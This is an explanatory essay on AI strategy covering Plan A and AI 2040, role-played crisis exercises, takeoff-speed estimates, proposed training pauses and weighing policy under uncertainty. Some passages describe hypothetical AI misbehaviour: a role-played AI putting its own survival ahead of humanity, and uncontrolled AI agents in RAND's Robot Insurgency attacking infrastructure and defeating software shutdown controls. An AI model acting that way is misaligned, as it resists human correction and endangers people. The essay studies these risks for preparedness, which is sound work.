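Arms control agreements have a poor record of lasting. Alexander points out that the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

In a reply to a reader, the project estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that its own deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040. Spread evenly over eleven years, that is about 6 percent a year. At that rate, a deal would have only about a one in five chance of lasting 25 years. The rate may well change over time, but this risk is why the project wants to finish the alignment work within a decade or so rather than simply wait.

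Two other things make a long deal harder. According to Alexander's account of the project's estimates, the countries may fail to find 1.5 percent of existing chips. The project calculates that a secret programme using those chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, so the danger grows as the deal goes on. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, nobody will be able to check every place where one might be trained.

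If the deal collapses, China and America will both have far more chips than when they signed it, and the race could go even faster than before. The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. Each country would rather destroy its machines than let that happen, so a collapse should leave both with roughly the computing power they had at the start, without a fight. This is ingenious, but it also requires a leader to destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment in the middle of a crisis, and Canada and Mongolia to accept that this would happen on their territory.

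Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials from the two sides staying in constant contact, rather than signing a treaty and leaving it alone. He compares this to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together even though the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project. Such contact would probably help the two sides adapt the deal. The wartime example is weaker evidence that the contact would happen, because the allies had a common enemy whose armies were already on the move.

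### Why one success story is not enough

The project regards a plausible success story as a minimum requirement for a plan. It compares this to requiring a blueprint and a budget from a construction firm before hiring it. A firm that provides both may still be the wrong choice.

A success story shows at least one route from the plan to a good outcome, but not how many other routes end badly. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of happening as written if the earlier steps did, the whole story has a 35 percent chance, even though each step looks likely. The plan might have a better chance than that, because a different route could also succeed. To find out, someone has to write versions in which a step fails and check whether the plan can still succeed.

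Writing only the successful version can make people worse at judging how likely a plan is to succeed. The project warns that people tend to rate an event as more likely once they can picture it easily, and its authors can picture the events of *AI 2040* more easily than anyone else. Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, objected that the scenario format makes a story look more coherent than it is. According to Hamamoto, the authors replied that Plan A leaves room to learn by trying. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the advice, also says the real world will probably be harder for people to understand than the one in the story.

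A plan can succeed without a success story, because it may work in a way that nobody foresaw. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that arms control took about forty years to build, piece by piece and in response to crises, without an overall plan. Kokotajlo agreed that people will probably muddle through this time too, if they succeed at all, but thought their chances would depend on how well they had prepared. A government that is improvising in 2029 can still use a chip registry or a tested retrofit if someone started work on it in time.

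## What role-played exercises add to written scenarios

In *AI 2040*, the same six writers decided what America, China and the AI companies would do. In a tabletop exercise, players divide such decisions among themselves, each taking a role and pursuing that role's goals. A facilitator presents the situation and usually decides the results of the players' choices.

### How an exercise runs

The designers of a role-played exercise choose a starting situation and assign the roles. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an exercise that the AI Futures Project based on *AI 2027*. About a dozen people took part. One played the US president, another the chief of staff, and a third represented everybody who works on AI safety. Each round took half an hour and covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

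Adler played the AI. Since nobody knows what values the first very powerful AI systems will have, he rolled dice to decide his character's values. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He notes that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could, which is a weakness of the exercise.

Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of a role-play Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues first tried in 2017, has stricter rules, described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). Normally, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides which kinds of AI research to fund. The teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and they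 can keep their choices secret.

The facilitator then works out all the results at once, a step called adjudication. Scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power help, but the facilitator still has to make many quick judgements, such as whether a government manages to nationalise a company or how safe a new AI system is.

Most exercises end with a debrief. At RAND, the facilitator asks the players to look back at their first decisions, and some groups also "backcast", working out what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. The debrief is probably the most useful part for finding actions with long lead times, because the players have just had to manage without whatever nobody had prepared.

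### Why players find moves that a writer misses

A writer can have the Chinese negotiator accept a treaty because the story needs one, but a person playing China has no reason to accept it for the story's sake. The AI Futures Project thinks its exercise automatically does much of the incentive-checking in scenario scrutiny, because all the players follow the incentives of their own roles.

A scenario's writer also knows every side's secrets and relies on only their own imagination. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. In a role-played exercise, another player can think of some of those things.

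Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players in Intelligence Rising often deceived each other, even after teams had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety. Companies told governments that they cared a lot about safety, but often gave it a low priority internally. When one bloc was about to win the race, the losing bloc often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. A single writer could have invented any of this, but would have had to keep remembering to have each side betray the other.

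Players have blind spots too. American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of opposing parties. A British AI researcher probably finds it even harder to play the Chinese leadership. So an exercise shows how the players think each side would follow its incentives, which may be quite different from what the real government would do.

In March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry met in Ottawa to discuss scenarios for 2030 without playing roles. The organisers had combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to get 30 possible futures, then picked a handful, most of them extreme. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports the results.

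Participants who discussed a superintelligence controlled by the United States argued about its possible benefits. Even without playing roles, they thought of a hostile move in which America pretends to destroy the system under an agreement but carries on in secret. But when participants discussed a superintelligence controlled by China, nobody identified a benefit, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Someone playing a Chinese leader would at least have had to explain why China wanted it.

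Even so, workshop participants wanted two things that governments lacked: emergency plans for the arrival of superintelligence, and an international system to monitor what the most advanced AI can do.

### Two Moonshots

Players in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises act as the president's security advisers. In the standard version they form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a cabinet-level group, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An exercise has 10 to 16 players, takes two hours and requires no preparation. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like today's, so it is close to a nearcast. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* used an earlier form of the method in the 1990s to study attacks on information systems.

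By October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of exercises.

The first report in the series, *Infinite Potential* by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players had to work out what each development meant for national security, discuss the options their staffs had prepared, and recommend one to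 the president.

The players first had to decide whether to believe claims that China could build AGI in a year and that the American company had already built it. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to have a standing arrangement for working with AI companies. They often favoured investing more money and relaxing energy regulations, and also considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

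The players disagreed about what to do, partly because they differed in what they feared most, according to Predd and colleagues. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

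The recommendations also depended on how much time the players thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. A player who believes that the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage will see a very short deadline. Players who took this view wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. A player who sees AGI as one more step in gradual improvement would probably think there was enough time for those procedures to work.

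Two advisers could therefore agree about what the company's AI can do and still give the president opposite advice. A government can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which tests it would run on a company's claim and what each result would mean. It would also need people who can run the tests and an agreement that lets them use the model. Supporters of racing and supporters of a deal with China both need this preparation, because each side's case depends on whether the claim is true.

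### What players lacked in other exercises

In a companion report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of Robot Insurgency. The exercise opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents that no one controls carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

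In the first turn, nobody knows who is behind the attack. Players would regard an attack by China as an act of war and want to move forces to deter an attack on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would want China's help to lock down networks at once. It would be very hard to do both, so players in all four runs wanted the government to invest in ways to trace AI-run attacks quickly.

They also wanted a way to shut down the dangerous machines without shutting down everything. Some thought this would take physical switches, since a rogue AI might disable software controls. Manufacturers would have to build the switches into their products long before the attack. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing for talking about rogue AI, set up early enough for both sides to be familiar with the problem.

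Different groups noticed different problems. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications networks that the response relied on. Two discussed how the public might react. If each group has a one in four chance of spotting a particular problem, the chance that at least one group will spot it is 68 percent with four groups and 94 percent with ten. This is a good reason to run a short exercise many times instead of a long one once.

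RAND ran its Viral Uplift scenario ten times, with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. Many specialists already wanted these, so the exercise did little to reveal a new gap, but it suggests that people who think through such a crisis feel the lack of early warning most.

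The 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024, exposed weak security and a lack of trust. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Companies usually cooperated only when a government made them, by partnering with them or nationalising them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome depends on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments, and that researchers have neglected how to write one. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposed promise to respect sovereignty is an agreement of this kind. The two groups move in overlapping circles, so their similar conclusions are weaker evidence than they would be if the groups had never met.

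### Who plays, and who writes the rules

RAND writes both turns of its exercises in advance. In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents spread in the second turn no matter how well the players chose in the first. The exercise can therefore collect players' ideas about what would help, but it can't test whether they would have worked.

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators decide what consequences the players' choices have. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran all 43 sessions and co-wrote the study. They acknowledge that they steered the stories, both deliberately and unintentionally. They filled in the record form for only 17 of the games, so much of the study relies on memory.

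A game's rules may sometimes produce its findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments in the game were slow and mostly reacted to events. But a team with only two policy actions per turn can't deal with many problems at once, so even a very competent government might have looked slow. Real governments may well be slow too, but the game isn't strong evidence of it.

The choice of players matters as well. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In Robot Insurgency, analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places. One group was all current or former government officials, 11 in total, while another had one official and 11 analysts,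 nine of them junior.

Inviting experts makes sense when looking for gaps, because an outsider wouldn't know what the government already has. But if all the experts share a mistaken belief, repeating the exercise with more of them won't reveal it.

None of these studies had a comparison group that studied the same problem without playing. It is therefore hard to tell how much the players learned from their roles and how much they would have learned from two hours of reading and discussion. (Researchers have run experiments on whether scenario planning in general improves decisions.)

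Even so, a single run can reveal a gap. If a former deputy secretary asks for a way to trace an AI-run attack and nobody in the room knows of one, someone can check the next day whether one exists. If it does, the government still has a problem, because the people who would need it don't know about it.

Repeating an exercise cannot show how likely its starting crisis is, because the designers chose that crisis. A perfectly realistic game might start with a particular crisis and end in war eight times out of ten. If the crisis has a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance that it happens and leads to war is 4 percent. If the crisis has a 50 percent chance, the chance of both is 40 percent. Another hundred games would improve the estimate of how often the crisis leads to war, but not the estimate of how likely the crisis is.

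Smith and colleagues planned to run Robot Insurgency again with some of the gaps filled, for example by letting players trace the attack quickly. If the new groups still can't agree on a response, that ability is worth less than the first groups thought. The new runs could also provide the missing comparison if RAND assigned players at random to the old and new versions and kept the rest of the scenario the same. In the first four runs, the designers made small changes to the scenario as they went along.

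## Which details of a scenario change what should be done

The designers of an exercise have to assume that its opening crisis happens, but the writer of a scenario makes a new assumption at every step. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Adding an eleventh such step lowers it to about 9 percent.

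Extra detail can also make a story easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others to estimate the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion probably made the break in relations easier to imagine, and people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, which is known as the simulation heuristic.

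A scenario can still be a useful guide, because an action rarely depends on every step in it. Suppose one recommended action is to develop sensors for a treaty, and the sensors will be useful if AI keeps improving, both governments become worried, and both are willing to sign. If those are three of the scenario's ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all three happen is 0.8³, or 51 percent. The sensors would be useful regardless of how the other seven steps turn out, such as who is president and which company leads.

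This argument works only if the writer has found every step the action depends on. If the sensors are also useless unless China lets technicians into its data centres and most of the chips can be found, the action depends on five steps and the figure drops to 33 percent.

The steps of a real scenario also depend on one another. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95 percent chance of happening if progress is fast and a 65 percent chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen is now 31 percent instead of 11 percent. The chance that the three steps that matter for the sensors all happen rises less, from 51 to 57 percent.

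### Changing one detail at a time

A detail of a scenario is decision-relevant if changing it would change what should be done now. To test a detail, an analyst can write down the action that seems best given the scenario, change only that detail, and work out the story again from there. If the analyst would still recommend the same action, the detail doesn't matter for that decision, however uncertain it is.

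In *AI 2027*, somebody leaks a memo about a misaligned model to the *New York Times*. If the leak had gone to the *Washington Post*, nobody would need to do anything differently. But the company would have been under less pressure to slow down if nobody had leaked the memo, which is a reason for lawmakers to protect whistleblowers now.

AI Futures Project acknowledges that a scenario doesn't show which details are "load-bearing", and that debates about it can get stuck on minor ones. Writers also can't easily show how confident they are in each event, because it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". The project puts some of this information in footnotes and supplements.

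In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work published the day after *AI 2040*, Larsen (2026) asks others to write scenarios that keep the plan's general outline but change one or more of its assumptions. He would also like to see rival plans described in similar depth, such as an international project to develop frontier AI or a treaty limiting each country's chips.

*AI 2040* contains a flowchart of policy options that works a bit like this test. As Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare, its first question is whether America should race through the intelligence explosion faster than China. People who think racing is good and people who think America has no choice follow the same branch, but they should respond differently to new evidence. If China turned out to be willing to accept a verified deal, only the second group would lose its reason to race.

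### Takeoff speed

If takeoff lasts five years, a government can watch its early effects and still have time to respond. If it lasts three months, the government can use little except what it has already prepared. A government can also try to slow takeoff, for example by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Whether a given limit is worth imposing depends on how much it would slow takeoff.

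According to Larsen, the project's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, the intelligence explosion would go 6 times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because better software makes up for some of the missing chips.

The model behind this estimate measures capability by effective compute, E, which is all the computing power used for training, with more weight given to computing done with better algorithms. If T is the computing power used for training each year and S is the efficiency of the software, E grows by TS a year, so its growth rate is TS/E. The growth rate of S is R/S^β, where R is research effort and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

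A company that loses nine-tenths of its chips has a tenth of the old T. It can also run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers, so R falls by some factor r, probably less than ten. But it takes longer to reach any given level of capability, and by then it has better software than it would have had at that level with all its chips. Once capability and software are growing at the same rate, the slowdown N is

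N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)).

If the difficulty of finding improvements rises very quickly, β is large and N approaches 10. If it doesn't rise at all, β is zero and N equals r. For example, if β is 1 and r is 3.6 (chosen to give a round answer), N is the square root of 36, or 6.

In some older models of takeoff, the slowdown would be much smaller, and a company that lost most of its chips could still progress at half its old speed or faster. These models multiply all the computing power ever spent on training by the efficiency of today's software, which wrongly treats new algorithms as improving training runs that finished years ago.

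The estimate of 6 comes from a simplified comparison between a company whose computing power stays constant and one whose computing power drops to a tenth and stays there. The second company cuts its experiments, AI researchers and training in the same proportion. The comparison assumes that neither company ever has to train a model from scratch, which probably makes the estimated slowdown too small. The estimated effect of computing power on research is based partly on a poll of AI researchers, and the largest uncertainty is how fast software is improving today. If the cut comes two years before AI automates coding, the median slowdown is closer to 5.

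Suppose takeoff would last one year without the cut. With it, the central estimate is six years, and the interval runs from three and a half to eight. If safety researchers need two years, even the low end of the interval is long enough, so the government can act without refining the estimate. If they need five, the cut might be too small, and the government should find out more or prepare a larger one.

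The date when takeoff begins can change recommendations just as much. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests that without a slowdown, the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028. On that timeline, in many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or very strong limits within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic therefore wants most non-technical people in AI safety to lobby the AI companies or the state of California, and to turn to Congress or the president only if an incident occurs that is about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack.

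If superintelligence arrives in 2033 instead, this advice would draw people away from treaties and institutions they would have had time to build. Jurkovic's main evidence is METR's November assessment of how far Anthropic has automated its research. That is good evidence that AI research is accelerating, but deriving a date for superintelligence from it also requires a model of takeoff.

### The leader's margin and the difficulty of alignment

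On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

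The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, by the AI Futures Project's calculations, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's other research continues, so its researchers can presumably spend the six weeks finding better algorithms and use them when the training run starts.

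Both descriptions of the delay can be right. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers and its lead, even if it has lost only a few days of research. The delay's main purpose was to make one model safer. If six weeks of security work stops a thief from stealing that model, the delay was worthwhile even if it gave the world no extra time.

The calculation also leaves out a staffing change at Anthropic. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could slow its progress further.

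Amodei also proposes waiting 60 to 90 days between finishing a much more capable model and using it to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
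|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so any error in it would affect both.

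Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that this proposal wouldn't provide that much time. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting almost six months.

Whether a few months of extra alignment work would be enough depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose America is nine months ahead of China. If alignment needs another six months of work, America can slow down on its own and still finish first. If it needs five years, China will catch up long before the work is done, so America needs an agreement with China. Increasing the lead from nine months to twelve changes neither conclusion. The exact size of the lead affects the decision only when it is close to the time the alignment work needs.

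Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long it will take to make the risk from AI very small. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research, and America's lead is nowhere near that long. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as America could without losing. Amodei thinks that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that AI can be built safely. But he adds, in a passage that Lifland quotes, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

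Amodei has named a detail that would reverse his recommendation. It would be even more useful if he and Lifland each said what evidence about alignment would change their minds, since companies could then look for that evidence before deciding how fast to develop AI.

### Whether anyone can steal the weights

An American company whose model weights are easy to steal has to secure them first, whether it then slows down for safety or carries on. Otherwise, slowing down may simply give a thief time to catch up, and carrying on may mean that every improvement the company makes helps the thief too.

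In *AI 2040*, the countries in the deal become confident by January 2030 that nobody can steal the weights, and they resume training more capable models. According to Larsen, the plan depends to some extent on the countries eventually agreeing whether theft is possible. It doesn't depend on the date, because countries that were clearly not confident by then could stay paused until they were.

If engineers take until 2032 to protect the weights, and everyone accepts that they have succeeded, training restarts two years late. The delay does harm but leaves the plan much the same. If instead American experts think the weights are safe in 2032 and Chinese experts don't, the United States will want to resume training while China will want to wait, and more time may not settle the argument. This is a good reason to start agreeing now on what tests a secure data centre would have to pass.

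Securing a model's weights wouldn't solve the whole problem either, because a rival can use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a method called distillation. Larsen wants better ways to limit how much capability a rival can gain this way. If a rival can gain most of it, companies would have to restrict who can use a model as well as who can copy it.

### Which abilities arrive first

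The order in which AI gains abilities can change what people should do, even if superintelligence arrives on the same date. For example, it could change whether a lawyer should spend the next two years on the terms of a US–China pause or on rules for AI agents that sign contracts and run businesses.

If a sudden intelligence explosion comes first, as in one of the futures that Forethought describes, the lawyer should probably work on the pause, because hardly anyone will have time to use the rules for business agents. If superintelligence turns out to be safe, it can also help write better rules.

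In another of Forethought's futures, AI transforms the economy before the intelligence explosion begins. People learn by trial and error how to manage AI agents that are roughly as capable as humans. Some people become enormously rich, while large numbers lose their jobs. By the time the explosion begins, society may be wealthier and better prepared, or it may be in turmoil. The lawyer's rules for agents would be useful for years in this future. Those rules, and work to keep power from concentrating in a few hands, could affect which condition society is in when the explosion begins.

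A third possibility is that AI first changes how people find information and make decisions. If the new tools are trustworthy, governments might be able to coordinate in ways that seem unrealistic today, so it would make sense to prepare more ambitious agreements. If the tools mislead their users, even a well-designed agreement could fail because leaders misunderstand what is happening. Forethought therefore suggests finding ways to measure how trustworthy these tools are.

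Forethought argues that people who think only about AGI are implicitly betting on the sudden explosion. It acknowledges some reasons to make that bet, such as that AI might improve too quickly for its earlier effects to spread, and that a few prepared people might have unusual influence in a crisis that surprised everyone else. But it expects systems short of AGI to have large effects before AGI arrives, because technology rarely advances in very large jumps. It also suspects that the sudden explosion gets too much attention because it is easier to picture, which would be another example of the simulation heuristic.

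People may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. If trustworthy forecasting and negotiation tools would help governments through an intelligence explosion, funders can pay for them now rather than wait to see if they arrive in time. The funding might be worthwhile even if it only moved the tools' arrival from a year after the explosion to a year before it.

### How idle chips can reverse a choice

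Under Plan A, the United States and China hold back dangerous new algorithms but keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable buildings. The extra chips would help make AI safer while the deal lasted, but if the deal failed, their owners could redirect them to an intelligence explosion.

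In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes the explosion 5 times faster, slightly less than the project's figure of 6. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

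If the factor were 3.5, the bottom of the project's interval, instead of 5, the explosion would still take only a month in 2033. The figure for 2040 is much less reliable, because it extrapolates from an estimate for a tenfold change to a ten-thousandfold one. Some experiments and training runs would probably take more than a few hours no matter how many chips were available.

How much the danger matters depends on how bad things would be without the deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion already has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But Davidson points out that if the risk of extinction is only 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion without the deal, Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

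The objection also complicates the choice between Plan A and an indefinite halt. The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A mainly because it would leave behind more safety research if the deal failed. Davidson argues that it would also leave far more chips.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice between a halt and Plan A can depend on whether the governments destroy the new chips if Plan A fails. Suppose either deal has a 40 percent chance of failing, and things go well 90 percent of the time if it holds. After a failed halt, things go well 40 percent of the time. After a failed Plan A, they go well 60 percent of the time if the governments destroy the new chips and 20 percent if they don't.

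| | Overall chance that things go well |
|---|---|
| Plan A, if the chips would be destroyed | 78% |
| Indefinite halt | 70% |
| Plan A, if the chips would survive | 62% |

Here Plan A is better only if the chance that the governments would destroy the chips is above 50 percent. The 40 percent chance of failure affects how much better one plan is than the other, but not which is better. The ranking could change if one deal were more likely to fail than the other. The halt would also have to stop the build-up of chips, because a ban on training alone could leave just as many of them idle.

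The project proposes mutually assured compute destruction to solve the problem, but Davidson has several doubts about whether it would work. A government might take days to detect a violation, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. The country that broke the deal could also copy its model weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres.

Davidson worries most that a government would not carry out its threat to destroy a rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back from attacking for fear of retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage China from destroying America's data centres, because America would then destroy China's. Each country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots to prevent it from quickly rebuilding, so carrying out the threat might mean losing most of the physical economy. Davidson calculates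 that China would also end up weaker relative to America, falling from about half as much computing power to a tenth as much.

One solution Davidson suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry and perhaps start a war.

The chips may be less dangerous than Davidson fears. The risk from an explosion probably depends not only on its speed but also on how much people know about alignment when it starts, and the years under Plan A should have added a lot to that knowledge. Countries also might not all go as fast as their chips allowed. These arguments are stronger if the deal fails in 2038 than if it fails in 2031, when researchers would have had little time to learn.

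Davidson sympathises with Plan A overall but leans towards a different version, in which countries stop building chips and chip factories and let capability grow slowly through better software. One drawback is that secret projects can steal an algorithm much more easily than a data centre. Another is that countries with fewer chips might have to rely on smaller models that reason in a form people can't follow, whereas more chips would let them run very large models that reason in readable text. Larsen is interested in seeing a scenario for this version, partly because limits on chips may be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

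Davidson isn't sure which version is safer, but would start by limiting chips because that choice is easier to reverse. If software turns out to be the more dangerous route, countries can build more data centres, although this will take a while. If they build the data centres first and then find they can't verify the deal, they will have to persuade the owners to destroy them.

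## Finding actions that hold up across different futures

Davidson prefers limiting chips first because that choice is easier to reverse. This approach suits someone who doesn't know whether chips or software is the greater danger and may not find out in time.

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different futures or on a model for estimating them. Life insurers don't face it. They can't predict which customers will die next year, but they can use records of millions of past deaths to estimate how many will. No such records exist for intelligence explosions. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems slightly too strong, since evidence about the speed of AI progress does accumulate, but it may come too late for measures that take a long time to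 prepare.

A robust action does acceptably well across many scenarios. In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for finding such actions. An analyst tests a plan against many futures, often thousands of runs of a computer model, to find those in which it fails. The analyst then works out what those futures have in common, changes the plan to cope with them, and tests it again. In scenario scrutiny, by contrast, the analyst looks for one believable future in which the plan succeeds.

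Planners looking for actions that hold up across different futures consider probabilities late, if at all. Once officials know, for example, that a plan fails only if takeoff lasts less than a year, they can debate that one risk instead of trying to forecast everything. Planners have used related methods for American defence, bank supervision and Dutch flood protection, but nobody has yet applied them seriously to AI, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Governments mostly rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top, as Britain did with influenza before COVID. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so it gives officials no reason to start in time on a defence that takes three years to build.

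### Regret and expected value

Suppose a government can pay for one of two programmes, or wait. One programme develops verification technology for a treaty, and the other retrains workers who lose their jobs to AI. The payoffs in this table are invented, and waiting has a payoff of zero.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 9 | 3 | −1 |
| Retraining | −1 | 5 | 1 |
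| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If AI progress plateaus, the treaty is unnecessary and the government's spending on sensors is wasted. In a fast takeoff, AI can do the workers' new jobs before they finish training for them.

The regret of a choice is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the future that happens. If takeoff is fast, a government that chose retraining gets −1 when it could have had 9, so its regret is 10.

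| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Retraining | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Waiting | 9 | 5 | 1 | 9 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is verification. If the government believes a forecast that gives fast takeoff a 10 percent chance, slow takeoff 50 percent and a plateau 40 percent, it can compare expected values instead. The expected value of verification is 0.1 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.0, and that of retraining is −0.1 + 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.8, so retraining is the better choice by this measure.

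The two rules disagree because the regret rule does not account for how unlikely a fast takeoff is. Verification does 10 points better than retraining in a fast takeoff and 2 points worse in either of the other futures, so it has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above one in six, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between the other two.

A government that has good reason to trust the 10 percent should choose retraining. But if its advisers' estimates run from 3 percent to 50 percent, their average doesn't mean much. The government can still use the regret table to compare the two mistakes. Wrongly choosing verification loses 2 points and wrongly choosing retraining loses 10, so it should probably choose verification unless it is fairly confident that the chance is below one in six.

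An awkward property of the regret rule is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones. Suppose an official adds a fourth option, a tax reform to share out the profits from AI, with payoffs of −5, 14 and 0. Verification now falls 11 points short of the best option in a slow takeoff, while retraining's largest regret is still 10. The choice switches from verification to retraining, even though the tax reform, with a largest regret of 14, is not chosen. Maximin, another cautious rule, picks the option with the best worst case. In the original table that is waiting, because each programme loses a point in some future. A government that always followed maximin would hardly ever prepare for anything uncertain.

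The government may not have to choose between the programmes. If it can afford both and their benefits simply add up, doing both has payoffs of 8, 8 and 0. That gives it the highest expected value (4.8) and the lowest maximum regret (1).

The result of either rule also depends on which futures someone chose to list. Without the fast takeoff column, retraining would be the best choice in every future, and there would be no need for a rule.

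### Two sets of futures

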